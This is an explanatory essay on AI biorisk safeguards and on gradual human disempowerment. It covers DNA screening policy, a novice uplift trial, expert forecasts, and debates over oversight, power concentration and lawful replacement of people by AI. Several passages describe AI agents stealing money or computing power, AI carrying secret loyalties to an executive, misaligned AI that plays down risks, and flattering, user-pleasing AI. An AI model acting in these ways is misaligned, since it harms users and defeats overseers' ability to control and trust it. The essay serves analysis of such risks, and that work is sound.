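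On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that covers only federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their funding.

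The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers or, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, benchtop machines already in use. 王 also reports doubts about whether the government's standards agency will get enough money for its new duties. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the policy's reach, because foreign firms that want American customers might adopt American rules without a treaty.

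In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those passed the test, 28% of suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. They therefore also want public information to stay too vague for a criminal to identify those suppliers.

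The timetable gives reason to doubt that institutions will use extra time well. The policy was due in August 2025 and takes full effect in October 2027, 26 months later. If AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period. AI companies, DNA suppliers and politicians of both parties support the policy, which is rare in this field, but it will still cover only part of the market.

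### A laboratory trial with novices

The urgency of these defences depends on how much AI helps people who could not otherwise make a virus. The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their biological safety filters switched off.

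The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

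Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggested modest help. The AI group succeeded more often at growing human cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others) and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any AI model.

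The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in 2025 but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could make success more or less likely. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and a determined person might learn to use AI better.

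The trial tested mid-2025 models, so its result may not hold for those of 2026. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. By the month Hong and colleagues published, METR's time horizon for software tasks had quadrupled since GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last weeks. Better software skills will not improve anyone's pipetting, but the DNA assembly task went wrong partly because the models analysed sequences badly, and AI has been improving quickly at that kind of digital work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite another 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology tasks.

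The physical barrier may also fall. NTI reports that automated laboratories are reducing the need for years of hands-on training. Repeating the trial would show how much has changed, and the METR post recommends doing so about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a question this important, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work.

### What the experts forecast

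The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under various scenarios.

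| Scenario | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. This is encouraging and supports current work on screening. But the safeguards included a requirement that leading models stay closed, which looks optimistic now that open-weight models are only a few months behind them.

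The absolute numbers are not very reliable. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' own figures implied that this should have raised the risk to 1.5%. But when the Institute asked a different panel of 77 people a similar question later that year, the median answer was 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about o3's result, or may have doubted that a written test is good evidence about laboratory work.

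That second panel also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the true figure. The panel's virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After seeing the result, the panel lowered its estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts had therefore overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, even though they had underestimated how fast it would improve on written tests.

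Events can't do much to correct these estimates either. The chance of a year without such an epidemic would be 99.7% if the true risk were 0.3%, and 98.5% if it were 1.5%. If 2028 passed without one, we would therefore have almost no evidence of which figure was right. The middle half of the second panel's first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Forecasts like these are more useful for comparing measures than for estimating the level of risk, because an expert may be wrong about the level and still be right that compulsory screening would remove a large part of it. They also show which evidence would change experts' minds. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to suppose that a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. The panel expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026,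 so a result anywhere near 25% should be a serious warning.

### Does biology favour attack?

Amodei thinks it does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, he argues that a pathogen spreads by itself and protection does not. Chan, Winter and colleagues make a similar argument about vaccines. He adds that defenders have to detect the pathogen first. Amodei allows that better technology could change this, but until then he would rely mainly on prevention. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

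Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report*. They note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also find it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still hold people back. The trial fits that summary, since most participants failed even though they had the materials.

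The case for defence is that an airborne virus has to travel through air, and while an attacker can design one to evade last year's vaccine, they can't design it to pass through a filter that stops particles of its size. A society with clean indoor air and sensitive early warning can therefore use the same defences against each new airborne agent. *Bioweapons* concludes that defence may ultimately win and that the main danger is in the years before defenders deploy what they have invented.

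Amodei's argument is strong against defences that begin only after detection, but much weaker against those already in place. Clean air could not replace vaccines, because it would not stop an agent that spreads through food or touch, but it is the part of biological defence that gains most from a slower takeoff, provided somebody pays for it. A country that equipped 5% of its indoor spaces a year would need ten years to reach half of them and 18 years to reach 90%. Half was not enough to stop the outbreak in the earlier example. The country could get enough protection sooner by starting with the schools, hospitals and trains where infections are most common.

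## Whether better defence prevents gradual disempowerment

A country could clean the air in every school, patch every hospital's computers and stop every AI agent that broke its rules, and its people could still lose most of their influence over their government and economy. This could happen without any attack if employers, officials and customers kept choosing AI over people because it was cheaper or better. Security and oversight help when an AI agent or a person tries to seize power illegally, but they do little about lawful choices like these.

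### How people could lose influence without an attack

The best-known version of this argument is in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper first released in January 2025. The paper starts with why institutions serve people. Elections and laws are part of the explanation, but institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them.

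People an institution needs can put pressure on it by refusing to cooperate. If a government cuts pensions and the train drivers go on strike, it may have to back down because nobody else can drive the trains. Once AI drives them, a strike by the drivers won't stop the trains.

In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their say in decisions, as managers left more decisions to AI. In culture, AI would produce more of the news, stories and companionship. Ideas that made people stop working or looking after themselves used to die out with the groups that adopted them, but that limit would disappear once the economy no longer depended on human work. The state would come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, so it would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

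These losses can reinforce one another. AI companies with large profits can lobby for laws that favour AI, the laws speed up the replacement of workers, and media made by AI may persuade people that this is normal. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of economic influence on some scale. If each point lost in the economy costs $b$ points in politics, and each point lost in politics costs another $a$ points in the economy, the total economic loss is

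$$L = 10 + abL = \frac{10}{1 - ab}$$

The total is about 13 points when $a = b = 0.5$ and about 53 when $a = b = 0.9$. If $ab$ reaches 1, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$, so the formula shows only how much the total depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and would no longer be able to secure them. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. For example, an accountant can lose their job to an AI system that does exactly what the firm wants.

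### Which defences help

Security and oversight are meant to counter an AI agent that might steal money, passwords or computing power and use them to get more. Patched software leaves the agent fewer computers to break into, a bank can freeze stolen money, and a monitor can raise the alarm. The agent incidents of 2026 showed that these defences can react too slowly, but faster alarms and stricter isolation would address that directly.

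People can also use AI to concentrate power in their own hands. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Obedient AI could do much of their work. Good security makes it harder for him to hack his opponents or steal a powerful model. Oversight helps if the overseer is independent of the person seeking power. An outside auditor, for example, might discover that a company's AI has secret instructions to put its chief executive above the law. But a monitor that reports to the chief executive only makes the AI obey him more reliably. Many ways of concentrating power, such as buying up competitors, are also legal.

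People can gradually lose control as AI lawfully replaces them, without any theft or plot. Suppose a town replaces its planning officers with an AI that decides faster and costs less. The AI is secure, and a monitor confirms that it follows the town's rules. Ten years later, no defence has failed, but nobody at the town hall understands planning well enough to question a decision.

| Measure | Against AI agents that steal resources | Against people who concentrate power | Against lawful replacement |
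|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired software | Leaves fewer computers to break into | Makes hacking and theft of models harder | No effect |
| AI-assisted oversight | Can catch and stop the agents | Helps if the overseer is independent | Confirms only that the AI does its job |
| Outside audits of AI companies | Can find weak controls | Can expose secret loyalties | Little effect |
| Shared ownership of AI companies | Little effect | Spreads wealth more widely | Replaces some lost wages |
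| Human decisions and appeals required by law | Little effect | Keeps people who can refuse orders | Keeps people in the institution |

The last two measures matter most for lawful replacement because they change who gets the income and who makes the decisions. If AI profits made up 40% of national income and a public fund owned a quarter of the companies, the fund could pay citizens 10% of national income. But a later government could cut the payments, and people living on dividends could not go on strike in response. Ownership would be safer if each citizen held the shares personally and courts reliably protected their property rights.

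Rules that require human decisions also cost money. If one country makes its banks employ human loan officers and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour's banks can offer cheaper loans. Countries could avoid this by adopting the same rules, just as AI companies could agree to slow down together, but each would have to check that the others complied.

### Can people copy whatever works?

Aligned AI might let people keep their share of power by competing for it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the conditions under which this would work. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

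Christiano applies a similar idea to the long-run future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with goals of their own control 1%. The people's share can be divided into 99 parts, each as large as the AI systems' share. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems might use, people with equal resources have an equally good one. Each part should then gain as much influence on average as the AI systems do, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence. They could decide later what to do with it.

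This is a good reason to think that a small group of rogue agents would not automatically take over a world full of capable, obedient AI. But it needs the people's AI to be nearly as effective as the rival's. If the rival's resources grow faster by $g$ a year, it draws level with people after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{g}$$

years. With a gap of five percentage points, that takes about 92 years. With a gap of 50 points, it takes about nine. A gap could arise because safe AI is slower or more expensive, or because people insist on approving decisions themselves.

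People also need things that a rival AI may not, such as food and air. A rival that can threaten the food supply can therefore put pressure on people that they may be unable to apply in return. People may also be persuaded to give resources away, or prefer to spend them now. A family that sells its shares to buy a house has less influence over the future, even if the sale was not a mistake by its own standards.

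Even if the assumption holds, it protects only humanity's combined share, not how that share is divided among people. If a thousand people owned everything, humanity could keep its 99% while nearly everyone lost their influence. The argument therefore applies best to rogue agents. It applies less well to a dictator, and it applies to lawful replacement only if ordinary people still own something for their AI to invest.

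### Defensive tools for everyone

Buterin pays more attention to this division of power in his case for defensive acceleration, because he wants people to hold the defensive tools themselves. People with good encryption and their own AI can more easily refuse when a state offers security only in return for the power to read every message. Widely held defences also weaken the argument that one powerful country must stay far ahead to keep the world safe.

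Such tools could do more than protect people from hacking. A tenant could use AI to understand a lease, and a worker could use it to compare her pay with her colleagues'. But better information helps in a negotiation only if the other side needs an agreement, and an employer that no longer wants human workers has little reason to make one.

If a citizen's AI runs in a company's data centre, the company can change it or switch it off. She can run an open-weight model herself, but it will usually be weaker than the best closed ones. It may be good enough to catch a scam but not to win a dispute with the tax office's AI.

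### How defence can shift power

The strongest defensive AI is also good at attacking, so companies and governments have reason to restrict it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's first partners got protection that other organisations had to wait for. The restriction probably made sense, but it let one company decide which banks and hospitals were protected first.

Governments can make such decisions too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy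 under their contracts.

The order would have affected a hospital that had started to rely on one of these models much as a successful attack on its security supplier would. More secure software at Anthropic would not have protected the hospital. A foreign government that expects another such order may also hesitate to oppose the United States on an unrelated issue.

Few countries can escape this dependence by training their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a leading model costs $100 million to train today, its equivalent in three years would cost between $800 million and $4.3 billion. They also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced systems.

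They think smaller countries can still control how they run AI and where they keep their data. Their proposals include guaranteed access to foreign models, open-weight models as a backup and shared computing centres for groups of countries, which would make a sudden cut-off less damaging. But they warn that the open-weight option is politically vulnerable, and that a country that replaces an American company with a Chinese model would then depend on China, at least for future versions. They also point out that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. A ministry can isolate its important systems and remove default passwords without a leading model, so these measures are especially good for its independence.

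Financial trouble at a provider could also interrupt the supply. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most leading AI companies have more debt relative to income than most other industries would tolerate. If a provider failed, its customers might all lose their defences at once. A government that feared this would have a reason to rescue the company, which would give the company more influence over the government.

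Defence can also shift power from people to AI when people stop practising the skills they need to check the AI's work. Human review became much less common at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Experienced engineers can probably still review code when they need to, but their successors may never learn how. If a team has 100 people who can check an AI's work, and each year loses ten and trains five replacements, it will have 50 after ten years and none after twenty.

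Some lost skills hardly matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. It counts this as disempowering only if the lost skill was essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. The ability to tell whether a monitor is right seems essential in this way. A company could preserve it by having staff check a random sample without AI. This takes working time every week, and the benefit may not show until something goes wrong.

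### Would people notice and respond?

Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of takeoff, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those disasters.

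Davidson's economic argument is that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can make more AI until those wages fall to little more than the cost of running it, and governments can tax the rest. People with money will also decide which films, newspapers and companions succeed. He expects those who choose well to do visibly better than those whom AI exploits, and others to copy them.

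Supporters of the thesis reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives only on investments may have nothing to fall back on. Legal ownership can also become a formality. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends them. Whoever produces most of the culture people buy also helps to form their tastes.

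The king is an awkward example for a theory that power declines without its being noticed, because English and French kings lost much of their power through wars and revolutions that everyone noticed. His case does show that a title can outlast the power behind it.

Davidson also expects aligned AI to warn people. A president or company chief could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where current policies were leading, hear that they would end in disaster, and agree with a few rivals to change course. Because disempowerment would be gradual, he thinks people will understand the problem better later and be able to use stronger AI to solve it. He would therefore leave much of the work until then, while treating coups and hostile AI as urgent.

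A warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing and able to act on it. Some leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and AI takes over afterwards. Others might want an agreement but disagree about its terms. Several heads of AI companies have said, without a superintelligent adviser to tell them, that racing is dangerous, and they have kept racing. Amodei, for example, called for slower development while his company went on training new models.

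It also matters whose interests the adviser serves. A reply under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigible AI, which helps people to notice and correct its mistakes, would solve this problem. Such an AI would help whoever has the right to correct it. A planning department's corrigible AI would let the department change its decisions, but a resident who objected would need an appeal, a vote or an AI of her own. An AI that follows its owner's rules might also refuse to help her organise a protest against the owner.

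Davidson offers a stronger version of the thesis than the one he criticises. He imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who let slightly misaligned AI run their affairs gain an advantage, then adopt beliefs that justify relying on it. They decide that AI deserves to pursue its own aims, or that the distant future doesn't matter, and they choose AI systems that play down the risks. Truthful AI is still for sale, but cautious people use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy.

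This version explains why the warnings might not work. It also depends on AI that is misaligned enough to waste human resources but never tries to seize power. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years, and they would either be aligned enough to make further progress or so misaligned that they might try to seize power. That is plausible, but it assumes companies would want AI that is truthful and serves its users' interests, when many might prefer AI that keeps customers paying.

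### Resistance and its limits

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that stories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that makes the losses worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as strikes, protests and new laws. The stories also assume much the same outcome everywhere, though the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

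The earlier formula can include resistance. If people win back $c$ points for each point they lose, the total loss becomes

$$L = \frac{10}{1 - ab + c}$$

With $a = b = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, people lose about 14 points instead of 53. If $c$ is only 0.1, they lose about 34. Much of the disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit's group is about the size of $c$ and whether it will shrink as AI replaces people.

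Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts show that people may well resist, but he admits that their direct effects were often short-lived. Unions later won better wages and shorter hours partly because factories still needed workers. Studios likewise still needed writers when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. This history therefore supports both his claim that people resist and the opposing claim that resistance works best while employers need the people resisting.

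Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. But he also expects AI to create supporters, since people whose jobs depend on AI companies would have reason to defend those companies. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls this a "social singularity".

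He makes a good case that a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely. But his argument is less reassuring than it is persuasive, because a society can fight over AI and still end up with most people powerless. His discussion of lock-in also counts against waiting. People build so much around early decisions, such as the choice of a railway gauge, that changing course becomes very expensive. If ministries and courts reorganise around AI in the next few years, voters in the 2040s may find it hard to reverse even an obvious mistake.

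### What conversations with Claude can show

The largest study of disempowerment in real use so far covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported how often these conversations might lead users to believe false things, leave moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper, so the team had reasons to favour either result.

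The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In one pattern, users spent 50 to 100 exchanges asking Claude to write their romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and apparently sent the messages almost unchanged. Some users later regretted messages that Claude had drafted and said the messages did not sound like them.

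Even rare problems affect many people when hundreds of millions use AI. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 conversations went badly wrong, 400,000 would go badly wrong every week.

The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. That trend was measured only in conversations where users chose to give feedback. If vulnerable people went from 5% to 10% of those giving feedback, the measured rate could rise substantially even with no change in Claude's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

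The users' ratings may matter more to the larger argument, because people gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. A company that trains its AI to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and a company that doesn't might lose customers. This is a small example of how competition could weaken people's control without an attacker. The ratings also count against Davidson's hope that people will quickly see which AI products are bad for them, though a thumbs-up given in the moment may not reflect what a user thinks a month later.

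However, the study measured individuals in single conversations, partly because privacy rules prevented the researchers from following people over time. By its definition, someone is empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her values, even if she has few choices. A clerk who loses her job to AI, asks Claude about it and gets an accurate answer would count as empowered. A man who lets Claude write his love letters might count as disempowered, even though his employer and his government need him as much as before.

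According to the study, the two may be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win and the people in them mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work may drift away from human values even though a person signs it off. Testing this would require records from institutions, such as how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, how much government revenue comes from wages, or how many organisations could still operate if their AI stopped working for a week. The fall in human code review is closer to this kind of evidence than anything in chat records, but it comes from a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI.

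### What slower growth changes

Slower growth in AI gives people more chances to act while institutions still need them. Suppose AI removes half of the remaining need for human labour every two years. After six years, an eighth is left, and a country that votes every four years has held one or two elections. If each halving takes six years instead, reaching an eighth takes 18 years, and the country holds four or five elections in that time. Voters could use those elections to spread ownership of AI companies or to require that judges be human.

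But the need for labour falls to an eighth either way, because the slower pace doesn't change anyone's reasons for replacing people. An employer who saves money by switching to AI in 2030 will probably also do so in 2036. People can't fix this once and for all as they can a software flaw, so extra years help only if people use them to change the incentives, or if AI stops improving before it can do most jobs.

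A slower process may even attract less resistance. If 12% of jobs disappeared in one year, the losses would probably dominate the next election. At 2% a year, the same loss would take more than six years, and each year's losses might look like an ordinary weak job market. Workers would benefit from having more time to retrain, but they might have less reason to organise before their employers stopped needing them.
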